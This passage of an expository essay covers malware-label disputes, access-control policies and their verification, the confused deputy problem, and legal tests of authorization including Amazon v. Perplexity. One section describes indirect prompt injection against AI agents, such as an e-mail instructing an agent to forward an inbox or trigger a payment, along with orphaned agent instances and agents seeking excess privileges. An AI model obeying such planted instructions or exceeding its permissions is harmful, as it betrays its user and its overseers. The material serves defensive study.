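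Judge Bumatay, dissenting, replied that "malicious" and "threat" cover a range of features and that there is no verifiable test for when they apply. He argued that a yes-or-no question isn't necessarily factual, giving the example of whether green is the best color. Enigma had offered official definitions of "threat", but one of its sources, the NIST glossary, has at least 20 definitions of the term, and they rely on words such as "adverse" and "harm". The majority had counted adware as malware, but Judge Bumatay doubted that people would agree on whether adware serves a nefarious purpose. He also pointed out that Malwarebytes had called only Enigma's web addresses malicious, not its programs, and that the user guide said some "threats" are not malicious.

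The majority and the dissent both relied on an earlier case about a guide to nutritional supplements. The court had treated the guide's five-star ratings as opinion because the publisher had to choose and weigh the criteria. The guide also awarded a medal to manufacturers that followed official manufacturing standards and had their labels certified by an approved laboratory. Anyone could check whether a manufacturer met these conditions, so a refusal to award the medal could be false. The majority thought "malicious" was similarly a claim that could be checked, while the dissent thought it was an opinion like the star ratings.

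The dissent is more persuasive on this comparison, because the majority's definition of malware contains no condition as definite as a laboratory certificate and relies heavily on the word "nefarious". But the majority is right that some labels can be proved false. If a scanner flags a calculator as a program that steals passwords, and the calculator only does sums, the label is false however "nefarious" is defined. The majority's definition also depends on what the creator intended, which is missing from the file but which a court can investigate through witnesses and e-mails. A statement can therefore be proved false in court even though no scanner could have checked it. The formal definitions of malware don't settle the case either, because each requires somebody to specify what the computer is supposed to do.

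The case went back to California, where Malwarebytes argued that a warning inside a product isn't advertising. On June 6, 2024, in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes Inc*, a judge in the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the suit and gave Malwarebytes two weeks to answer the complaint. *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law*, a critical post on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that the court found it plausible to treat the labels as advertising because they appeared during a free trial, next to a button marked "Upgrade Now". Enigma could proceed with its claims of false advertising, deceptive business practices and interference with its customer relationships. The rulings up to and including that order dealt only with whether Enigma had alleged enough to continue, and none decided whether its software was in fact malicious or a threat.

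### Using the labels as ground truth

If the majority is right, calling software "malicious" is a factual claim, which can be wrong even when 60 engines agree on it. A researcher can then ask what share of a dataset's labels is wrong and look for better evidence, such as an analyst's report or the software author's messages. PUP labels still need separate treatment, because the majority considered them too vague to be true or false. If a dataset merges them with "malicious", its labels don't all measure the same thing.

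In the dissenting view, a label records a company's opinion of a program. A detector that matches 98% of the labels matches the companies' opinions 98% of the time, and it makes no sense to ask how often the companies are wrong. Researchers can still find clerical errors, such as an engine that departs from its own criteria, and ask whether users agree with the companies.

The majority's view fits ransomware and programs that steal passwords, where informed people rarely disagree once they know what the program does and who sent it. The dissent's fits adware and much of the grayware in the macOS dataset.

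The lawsuit may also affect how security companies vote. Goldman predicts on his blog that most of them will never again flag a competitor's product, even when they should. The Harvard Law Review's comment on the 2023 ruling, *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc*, likewise warns that companies may become too cautious about flagging borderline threats. If they do, a bad program from a company that is likely to sue will get fewer flags than the same program from an anonymous author, and a threshold could then label only the anonymous author's program malicious. Enigma alleges the opposite error, that a company flagged a harmless program because a rival makes it.

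As with network traffic, a dataset maker can guard against both by recording where each label came from. For SpyHunter 4, the maker would record that Malwarebytes classed it as a PUP and a threat from October 5, 2016, under criteria introduced that day. Enigma and Malwarebytes could both accept that entry, and researchers could use it to leave out verdicts on competitors' products.

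## Writing an access policy and checking it

A company can write down in advance what its own employees, devices and programs may do. A computer can then apply this access policy to every request without judging anyone's intentions, whereas detectors deal mostly with strangers, whose purposes the company can only guess. People still have to decide whether the policy permits the right things, and check again as staff and projects change.

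### The access matrix, roles and attributes

An *access matrix* is a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and a list of rights in each cell. A small company might have this one:

| | Customer list | Salary file | Printer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | read | | use |
| Payroll manager | | read, write | use |
| Payroll program | | read | use |

A company with 5,000 employees and a million files would need five billion cells, so administrators write rules from which a computer can work out any cell. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, present a language for such rules from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Their example is an app for shared to-do lists, with rules based on:

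- *roles*: members of the "admin" team may do anything in the app
- *attributes*: a user may do anything to a list whose "owner" field names that user
- *relations*: a user may see a list if they are among its readers or editors

Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids something overrides every rule that permits it. The app can therefore stop interns from creating lists even though another rule lets all users create them.

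The rules take effect only where the app consults them. An *enforcement point* is code that intercepts a request, sends the user, action, resource and circumstances to the policy engine, and lets the request through only if the engine permits it. If a programmer forgets to put one behind the "export all lists" button, anyone can export the lists, and no check of the policy will reveal the mistake.

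### Whether a right can leak

An access matrix changes as people share files and create accounts. Suppose the owner of a file may make anyone an editor, and an editor may let anyone read the file. Ann makes Bob an editor so that he can fix some typos. Bob then gives read access to Carl, which Ann would never have done. The rules permitted both steps, but Ann may not have realized that making Bob an editor would also let him share the file.

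Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied this problem in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). In their model, a system has a fixed list of commands. Each command checks whether certain rights are in the matrix and, if so, changes the matrix. Langweg's *HRU Harrison Ruzzo Ullman Model* lists the six possible changes: adding or deleting a right, creating or deleting a subject (a user or program), and creating or deleting an object (such as a file). The *safety question* is whether any sequence of commands can give a subject a particular right to an object. An owner who shares a file on purpose also gives someone a new right, so anyone asking the question must first decide which users to trust and leave them out of the analysis.

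Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system. The proof uses an access matrix to imitate a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape:

1. Create one subject for each square of the tape, and give each subject a right over the next one to keep the squares in order.
2. Record the symbol on a square as a right that its subject has over itself. Record the machine's current state in the same way, on the square it is reading.
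3. Turn each instruction of the machine into a command that checks for the old symbol and state and replaces them with the new ones. If the machine needs more tape, the command creates a subject.
4. The right that stands for "halted" can then appear in the matrix only if the machine halts.

An algorithm for the safety question would therefore determine whether any Turing machine halts, which Turing proved impossible.

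This result doesn't apply to some restricted systems. The question is decidable if every command makes only one change, though *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, corrects the original proof of how hard this case is. Such systems are too limited for most purposes, because no command can both create a file and record its owner. The question remains undecidable if deletions are banned and rights can only accumulate, according to *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides. But the textbook chapter *Foundational Results* notes that an algorithm can answer the question in time proportional to the system's size for a specific system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented, also in 1976.

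Most policy checkers now in use avoid the problem by analyzing a single, fixed policy. They consider every possible request but no sequence of commands. Their policy languages are also restricted. Cedar, for example, has no general loops, and its designers chose its features so that every policy can be expressed in a decidable logic. Ann can't use these checkers to find out what Bob will do with his rights. If a policy lets an employee edit it, a check may correctly find that outsiders have no access today, but the employee could let them in tomorrow. *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning* notes that finding such routes to greater privileges often requires analyzing how resources in different services are connected.

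### Asking a solver whether outsiders can read the data

AWS customers can store files in the cloud and attach a policy to each storage area. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, a tool that translates such a policy into a logical formula and passes it to an SMT solver, a program that tries to find values that make a formula true or prove that none exist.

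Suppose a company keeps its payroll files in a storage area called "payroll", with two rules:

- Allow anyone to read any file in "payroll", provided that if the request names a private network, it is the office network.
- Deny trainees access to the file "directors".

In the formula, *p* is the person making the request, *a* the action and *r* the file. *N* is true if the request names a private network, and *n* is the name of that network. The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and → means "if … then".

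*Allow: a = read ∧ r is in payroll ∧ (N → n = office)*

*Deny: p is a trainee ∧ r = payroll/directors*

*Granted: Allow ∧ ¬Deny*

The company wants to know whether anyone outside can read the files, so it has to define "outside". It decides that a request comes from inside if it names the office network. The solver then has to find values that satisfy

*Granted ∧ ¬(N ∧ n = office)*

It finds some: *p* = a stranger, *a* = read, *r* = payroll/directors, *N* = false. These values mean that a stranger on the public internet can read the directors' salaries. The request includes no private network name, so the condition on that name doesn't apply. The administrator may have read the rule many times without noticing this. Backes and colleagues give a similar example, in which a condition meant to limit who could send messages to a queue let in everyone whose request lacked the relevant field.

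The administrator changes the condition to *N ∧ n = office*, so a request must name the office network. The formula now requires the same statement to be both true and false, so the solver finds that no possible request satisfies it.

But the answer depends on how the company defines "outside". A visitor on the office network can still read the payroll files, while an employee working from home can't. AWS had to make a similar choice for a feature that blocks public access to customers' data. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) describes AWS's definition, under which a policy is public if it lets in anyone outside the small set of accounts, networks and users that it names as trusted. This definition requires no information from the customer, so the feature can work with one click, but the feature can't detect that the customer has named the wrong account.

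Speed is rarely a problem. In a sample of a million real questions, Zelkova answered 99% within 160 milliseconds. Wildcards in file names do make the general problem PSPACE-complete, meaning it is decidable but no known method is fast in every case. If the solver runs out of time, the tool returns "unknown".

Solvers can also compare two policies. In an example from Cutler and colleagues, one of the to-do app's rules lets all users create lists and see which lists they own, while another bans interns from creating lists. A programmer tidies up the policy by merging the ban into the first rule, which also stops interns from seeing which lists they own. The solver detects the change by finding a request from an intern to see their lists, which only the old policy allowed. Such checks took about 75 milliseconds on average.

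### Listing who has access

Few AWS customers can write a formula that specifies what their access policy should allow. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, by Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, therefore presents a method that answers "who has access?" instead of "is this policy correct?". AWS uses the method in IAM Access Analyzer, which it launched in December 2019. The tool produces a short list of findings, each describing a group of requests that the policy allows, and a person decides whether that access is intended.

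One of their examples can be retold with a company that has two private networks, A and B, and an outside accounting firm. The policy allows requests from either network, and also any request from the accounting firm. It then denies every request from network B unless it comes from the company's own staff. The analyzer reduces this to three findings:

| Who has access | What the company has to decide |
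|---|---|
| Anyone on network A | Do guests or contractors use this network? |
| The accounting firm | Does the firm still work for the company? |
| The company's staff on network B | Do all of them need the data? |

The findings cover every request that the policy allows, so if every finding is acceptable, the whole policy is. They may cover slightly more than the policy allows, so a reviewer may worry about access that nobody has. For instance, the second finding includes requests from the accounting firm on network B, even though the policy denies them.

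If the company marks a finding as intended, the tool archives it. Otherwise, the tool links to the policy so that someone can edit it, and checks the new version automatically. In tests on 165 of the more complex policies in use, the tool took less than half a second per finding for all but one. The tests measured how short the lists of findings were and how quickly the tool produced them, but not how often customers marked the findings correctly.

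The solver can't mark them instead, because two companies could have the same policy even if one still employs the accounting firm and the other's contract with it ended in March. The analyzer would give both the same list. The contract would show which case applies, but it isn't in the record.

### ARIA's example of a private network

A fixed policy is easier to check than a system that constantly adds and removes devices. Ammann proposes a proof for such a system in ARIA's call for proposals. Many organizations use WireGuard, a program that creates encrypted connections between devices, to link laptops, servers and industrial equipment into a private network. A *control plane* manages the network by specifying which devices each one may contact and distributing the keys they need.

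The verified control plane would take the devices' identities, the access policy and the current state of the network as inputs. Its central property might read:

*if device d has the configuration to reach device e, then both are enrolled and the policy permits d to reach e*

Engineers would first prove that this property holds for an empty network, and then that every operation preserves it, including enrolling a device, changing its keys, changing the policy and revoking access. The property would therefore hold after any sequence of operations. Omohundro's reply about the halting problem also applies to the 1976 theorem, because the engineers only have to verify a system they design themselves.

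The attacker in Ammann's threat model can tamper with the control plane's messages, try to enroll an unauthorized device, or take over a legitimate device and use it to reach others. The proof would assume that WireGuard's encryption works and that identities are issued correctly. As with the SSH server, "authorized" therefore means that the policy permits access by whoever the identity system identifies as the requester.

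Every theorem could be true and the network could still fail its owner in several ways:

- An administrator puts the payroll server in the group "test machines", which every programmer may reach.
- An intruder phones the help desk, poses as a new employee and gets a laptop enrolled.
- A thief takes an enrolled laptop while it is unlocked, and can reach everything its owner could.
- The administrator hears too late that an employee has left.
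- A server is offline when the control plane revokes a device, and accepts a connection from that device before it receives the update. The proof may cover only the instructions that the control plane has issued, not what each machine has done with them.
- The payroll server is also reachable through an old modem that isn't part of the WireGuard network.

A better specification could cover the offline server, for example by requiring each machine to refuse connections until it has the latest update. The mistaken group, the false employee and the late notice all introduce errors into inputs that are assumed to be correct in the proof.

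### How policies drift from what people want

An access policy that initially matches its owner's wishes rarely continues to match them. Employees quickly call the help desk when they lack access they need, but hardly anyone reports having too much. Administrators therefore hear mostly about rules that are too strict, and they can end the complaints by granting more access than the job requires.

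Rights also outlast the reasons for them, for example when a project ends or an employee moves to another department. AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions) add new versions of this problem because an agent can hand part of a task to other agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "orphaned instances", which keep running after someone has shut down the agent that supervised them. It adds that if someone revokes a permission during a long task, the change has to interrupt the agents. Checking permissions only at the start would let the agents keep using rights they had lost.

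Hospitals deliberately loosen their access policies for emergencies. An unconscious patient may arrive on a ward where nobody has the right to open their record, and refusing access could kill them. Many hospital systems therefore let staff override the policy and open the record after giving a reason, which is often called "breaking the glass". The hospital relies on someone reviewing these reasons afterwards.

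Rostad and Edsberg's *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (2006) examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital and found that overrides were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptional. Searching the log for misuse was infeasible because the log was huge and many of the recorded reasons for overrides were uninformative or came from a preset list. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, cites a study of access control in Norway in which 12,298 members of staff, roughly 45% of users, had opened about half of 100,000 patient records through an override.

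These figures may mean that the ordinary rules failed to cover ordinary work, such as a specialist advising on another ward's patient. They do not show that the staff were snooping. Rostad and Edsberg used the informative reasons in the log as a starting point for new requirements that would make such overrides unnecessary. If specialists often enter "asked for a second opinion", for example, the hospital could give them access whenever a colleague requests one. Fewer overrides would remain, and they would be easier to review.

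A proof about such a system can be correct but almost useless. "Nobody opens a record unless the policy permits it" holds even if every employee opens every record, because the policy permits overrides. The hospital can prove something more useful, for example that every override creates a log entry that the employee who used it can't delete. Someone still has to read the entries and decide which overrides a court or an employer would regard as authorized.

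### The confused deputy

In 1988, Norm Hardy described a problem that can arise even when every user and program has only the rights it needs. A compiler that customers paid to use kept usage statistics in a system directory, so it had the right to write files there. The same directory contained the billing records. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one customer named the billing file. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

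Hardy called the compiler a *confused deputy*. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines the problem with four conditions: a user lacks a right, a deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the right because of that request. This definition is exact but too broad, because a login page also meets all four conditions when it does its job of looking up a stored password that the visitor may not read. To distinguish the compiler from the login page, somebody has to specify which uses of the deputy's rights are part of its job.

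Capabilities, the unforgeable tokens that some systems use for isolation, solve the compiler's problem. A customer who wants debugging information must give the compiler a token for the output file, and the compiler uses that token to write it. No customer has a token for the billing file. The compiler uses its own token only to write the statistics.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a related rule under which an AI agent working for a chain of people and programs may do only what every member of the chain may do. Applied strictly, the rule would have protected the bills. But it would also have stopped the compiler from recording statistics, because customers may not write to the statistics file either. A system that uses the rule therefore needs a way to separate what the deputy does for the user from what it does for its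 owner.

### AI agents that hold a user's credentials

An AI agent that manages someone's e-mail and bank account usually has that person's rights to both. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) notes that such agents by default have full access to all their tools and data at all times. The agents also read e-mails and web pages written by strangers, who can include instructions in the text. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*.

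*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user asked only for a summary. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the bank makes the payment. The bank can verify the credential, but it can't tell that the instruction came from a stranger's e-mail.

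In the compiler's case, the customer had no right to change the billing file, so limiting the compiler to the customer's rights would have stopped the damage. The same limit works in an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), where an employee asks an agent with access to the personnel database for everyone's salary. But the user with the invoices and the agent both have the right to make payments, so the policy can block the payment only if it reflects the task as well as the user.

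Nobody is in a good position to write such a policy. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that an ordinary program has a developer who can set its permissions, while an agent has a user who types a request in everyday language and may know nothing about security. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write the policy and use a solver to control how it changes. The rules state which tools the agent may use and with what inputs, and a simple program checks every action against them. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain e-mail:

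1. The first policy permits only a search for that e-mail.
2. The list turns out to ask for a summary of recent e-mails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. The language model proposes rules that permit this. The solver finds that they allow actions the old policy didn't, so the change needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model proposes allowing messages to that name only. The solver confirms that the new policy allows nothing extra, and the change takes effect automatically.
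4. One of the recent e-mails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. If this fools the model into proposing a rule for sending e-mail, the solver detects that the policy would expand, and the user can refuse.

The solver guarantees that the agent's permissions never grow without approval, even if an attacker controls what the language model proposes. Shi and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, travel and banking tasks with injected attacks:

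| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defense | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no later changes | 2.5% |
| All changes approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

On a second benchmark, ASB, automatic approval reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 70.3% to 3.9%, and the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. Most of the protection evidently comes from the policies the language model writes, because only 1% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded under automatic approval, where the solver's guarantee has no effect. However, these results are from fixed benchmarks, and a model's good record on them is weaker assurance than a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker writes.

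Policies of this kind cannot stop some attacks. If the task is to buy a kettle, a seller can plant text that persuades the agent to choose an overpriced one, and the purchase stays within the permissions that the task requires. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that only change what the agent tells the user.

The guarantee depends on the person who approves the expansions. Only 6% of the policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval, so the burden may be light. But *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been legitimate, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The same paper cites a test in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30% of cases, so agents probably request more access than they need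 even for some legitimate tasks.

In the to-do example, the list and the injected instruction both reach the agent as text in an e-mail, and either can lead to a request for wider permissions. The user can tell them apart by remembering what the list was for and noticing that the outside address is unfamiliar. This is harder if the attacker registers an address that differs by one letter from the user's accountant's address.

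## Deciding whether permitted access was authorized

When an access policy lets someone in and the owner later objects, the dispute is usually over whether anyone with the right to consent to the access did so. Both sides usually agree about what the machine did, since the log records a correct password or an accepted message.

Courts have had to settle many of these disputes, because hacking laws generally make access a crime only if it is unauthorized. The main US law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), prohibits intentional access to a computer "without authorization" but doesn't define the phrase. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 defines an act as unauthorized if the person doing it isn't entitled to decide whether it may be done and doesn't have the consent of anyone who is. A court still has to determine who was entitled to decide and what they consented to.

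### Three tests

Most arguments about authorization rely on one of three tests:

- *The code test*: access is authorized if the system's technical barriers let it through.
- *The terms test*: access is authorized if it complies with what the owner has stated, for example in a contract, a staff policy or a letter.
- *The expectations test*: access is authorized if people who use such systems would commonly expect it to be allowed.

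The tests give the same result for most ordinary logins, but not for the former clerk who copied the customer list with a password that still worked. That access passes the code test and fails the other two.

A computer can apply the code test, and users can find out in advance what it allows. Taken literally, though, the test makes every successful hack authorized, because the code let the hacker in. Its supporters therefore add that access gained by tricking a program isn't authorized, but then they need a way to distinguish tricking a program from using it.

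The terms test leaves the decision to the owner, who is usually entitled to make it. But owners rarely foresee the case in dispute, and long terms can turn trivial acts into crimes. If a dating site requires honest profiles, a user who claims to be five years younger would be accessing the site without authorization.

The expectations test can handle cases that neither the programmer nor the lawyer thought of, but it gives no clear answer when a technology is too new for people to have settled expectations.

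### Four court cases

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that spread across the early internet. He wanted to expose weak security, but the worm copied itself much faster than he had planned, and many computers crashed or became unusable. Prosecutors charged him under a provision that covered access without authorization, but not access that exceeded authorization. Morris argued that he had accounts on computers at several universities, so he had at most exceeded his authorization.

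In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected this argument. Morris's worm entered other computers partly through flaws in a program that delivers e-mail and another that provides information about a computer's users. The court found that he had not used either program "in any way related to their intended function", since he was not sending mail or looking anyone up. This *intended function* test distinguishes exploiting a program from using it. Like Dullien's account of exploitation, it depends on what the designers wanted the program to do.

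The intended function test does not help when someone uses a program as its designers intended, but far too much. In 2004 David Lennon, a British teenager who had lost his job at an insurance company, ran a program that sent the company about five million e-mails, most of which appeared to come from its human resources manager. A judge found that Lennon had no case to answer, because the company's server was built to receive e-mail and each message was of a kind it accepted every day.

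The High Court reversed that decision in *DPP v. Lennon* (2006). It accepted that anyone who runs an e-mail server consents to receiving e-mail, even from strangers, but held that this consent doesn't cover messages sent to disrupt the system rather than to communicate. One of the judges compared the company to a householder who lets people put letters through the door but has not agreed to a letterbox choked with rubbish. He also suggested imagining that Lennon had asked the company first. It would have had no reason to refuse one e-mail about his dismissal, but it would have refused the rest.

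In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Facebook had told the defendant to stay out, which neither of those owners had done. Power ran a website where people could manage several social media accounts in one place. With its users' permission, it entered their Facebook accounts and sent their friends invitations to a promotion. On December 1, 2008, Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop, and then blocked the internet address Power was using. Power switched to other addresses and continued.

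The Ninth Circuit held that Power could reasonably have thought its users' permission was enough until the letter arrived, but not afterwards. It compared Power to someone who goes to a bank to fetch a friend's jewelry from a safe deposit box. The visitor needs the friend's permission, but if they turn up with a shotgun and the bank bans them, they need the bank's permission too. The court also held that breaking a website's terms of use is not, by itself, hacking.

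In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), prosecutors charged Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, with exceeding his authorized access to a police database. He had taken money to look up a license plate. He used his own login, which was still valid, but his department allowed such searches only for police work.

The Supreme Court reversed Van Buren's conviction by six votes to three. The majority described authorization as gates that are "up or down", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a system, or an area within it such as a folder or database. Van Buren could enter the license plate records, so his purpose made no difference under this law. The majority feared that the government's reading would make millions of people criminals, including employees who send a personal e-mail from a business-only office computer. The dissenters replied that permission is ordinarily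 given for a purpose, as when a valet may park a car but may not take it for a joyride.

In a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies can count too. Suppose an intern's contract forbids opening the salary folder, but the folder isn't locked. If the intern opens it, the computer's log will be the same whichever rule applies. The intern may have committed a crime if a contract can serve as a gate, but has not exceeded authorized access if only technical barriers count.

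| Case | Did the code let the person in? | Had the owner forbidden it? | Would people expect it to be allowed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Morris* | Yes, partly through flaws | Not explicitly | No | Unauthorized |
| *Lennon* | Yes | Not in advance | One e-mail, but not millions | A case to answer, because consent has limits |
| *Power Ventures* | Yes, after it changed addresses | Yes, by letter | Disputed | Unauthorized after the letter |
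| *Van Buren* | Yes | Yes, for that purpose | No | Not a crime under the CFAA |

The literal code test gives the same answer in every row, so it can't explain the results. The owner had forbidden the access in both *Power Ventures* and *Van Buren*, but the outcomes differ. The most plausible explanation is that Facebook had told Power to stay out altogether, while the police department had only restricted what an officer could do after entering. Despite the outcome in *Van Buren*, the search was unauthorized in the ordinary sense, since the department hadn't agreed to it and could have dismissed the officer for it.

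### Kerr's argument from social norms

The law professor Orin Kerr argued in a 2016 essay, *Norms of Computer Trespass*, that authorization always rests on social norms, even when judges seem to rely on code or contracts. Physical trespass law works the same way. Customers don't need a sign to know that they may enter a shop through the door during opening hours but not through a back window at night. They infer this from the kind of place, the means of entry and the circumstances.

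Morris's worm got in by a route that wasn't meant for entry, while Lennon's e-mails used a permitted route but in numbers that no sender would think acceptable. For the web, Kerr proposed that a password requirement should mark the boundary of authorized access. Under his proposal, a public page is open to everyone, whatever its terms of use, while an account behind a password is closed to people without permission. Someone who got the password from the account holder is authorized while acting on the account holder's behalf, so on Kerr's view Power had a better case than the court recognized.

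Kerr acknowledged that many norms about computers were still unsettled and argued that judges should choose the rule that works best in those cases. This is a weakness in criminal law, because people need to know in advance what could send them to prison. It also makes it harder to write a specification, because a proof needs a fixed rule and a norm may change. But the argument explains why even a complete log and a complete contract don't settle every case, since somebody has to interpret them using expectations about how people normally behave.

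### Amazon v. Perplexity

Expectations about AI agents are particularly unsettled. In 2025 the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant, which can shop for its user. The customer signs in to Amazon and asks for, say, a kettle. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the Assistant then works like this:

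1. The browser on the customer's computer loads a page from Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The Assistant carries them out in the customer's browser, which sends the next request to Amazon.

The customer has agreed to all this, but Amazon has not. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not be authorized in the store. Perplexity declined to have the browser send a label that would have let Amazon recognize and block the Assistant. Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got around it (PPC Land, *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*).

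Amazon (2025) sent Perplexity a letter on October 31 demanding that it stop using its AI tool, Comet, to shop on Amazon. The letter objected that Comet concealed itself, put customers' data at risk and gave them a worse service, for instance by not offering to add a product to a delivery already on its way. Amazon sued on November 4, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud (Bloomberg Law, 2025). Perplexity replied that customers' passwords stayed on their own computers and that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

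Amazon also alleges that the Assistant's requests looked like ordinary browsing, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). If so, a customer's click and the Assistant's click can form a same-bytes pair. An identifying label would distinguish them only if the agent's maker included it, so Amazon could use it to block labeled agents but not disguised ones.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept the Assistant out while the case continued. She found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorized the access, whether or not its customers had, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. She considered it a close question, as Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes.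 The injunction never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it while considering Perplexity's appeal.

At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the customer might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. He added that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy", according to a report carried by Stockopedia. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in an address and card details at checkout. Amazon answered that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as acting like an efficient human shopper.

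#### The ruling of August 4, 2026

The Ninth Circuit canceled the injunction without choosing between the analogies. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer, that it did so without authorization or beyond what was authorized, that it thereby obtained information, and that the loss came to at least $5,000 within a year. The judges considered only who had done the accessing. They reasoned as follows:

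1. To access a computer means to enter it.
2. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and that word refers to people and companies.
3. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person", so it can't be the one who accesses Amazon.
4. Perplexity's servers only receive screenshots and send instructions. They never communicate with Amazon's servers directly.
5. The customer's browser does communicate with them, so the customer is the one who accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

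The judges relied on the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) for the technical facts in the fourth step. EFF, a digital rights group, filed the brief with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason. That law defines access more broadly, but it too applies to the person who accesses a computer or causes the access.

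The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favor. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could make customers criminals for using an AI-assisted browser. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, since much of it concerned the risk that the Assistant might not pick the best product or price.

The judges decided only what "access" means under these two laws, on the evidence so far, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. They wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Cooley notes that the answer could change if an AI company had more control over its agent or if its servers contacted the website directly. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through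 its terms of service.

McCarthy considers the ruling a clear improvement on the district court's decision, but the ruling depends heavily on how messages travel. Power and Perplexity both had their users' permission. Both received letters telling them to stop, and both got around technical blocks, if Amazon's allegations are true. The judges distinguished the two mainly because Power's own systems caused messages to be sent on Facebook, while Perplexity's instructions passed through the customer's computer first. That distinction has no bearing on whether Amazon agreed to the access, but software companies can design products around it, and Ropes & Gray advises them to consider it.

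The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, objected that the ruling "creates profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does. In its brief, summarized in MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026), the association argued that the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant.

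In comments on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue its customers instead, since they are the ones who access the site. A hacking claim against them looks weak. Amazon has given them accounts, so the gates are up for them in *Van Buren*'s sense, and under *Power Ventures* breaking the terms of use is not enough by itself. A contract claim is more plausible. Goldman worries that the success of such claims could expose people to serious liability for visiting a website without first studying its rules, but he also sees the case for letting Amazon enforce a clearly stated preference.

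#### The state of the case

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling on August 18 (Yona, 2026). It argued that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which AI agents may enter their sites (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

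Amazon returned to the district court on September 21 with an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. Ropes & Gray gives the example of hiQ, which collected public profiles from LinkedIn. The Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that this did not amount to access without authorization. The district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

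*Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) first reported that Amazon had started to block Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Muse's users saw a message saying that an unauthorized AI agent was violating conditions the users had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' passwords. Meta had already said that Muse can't see the passwords.

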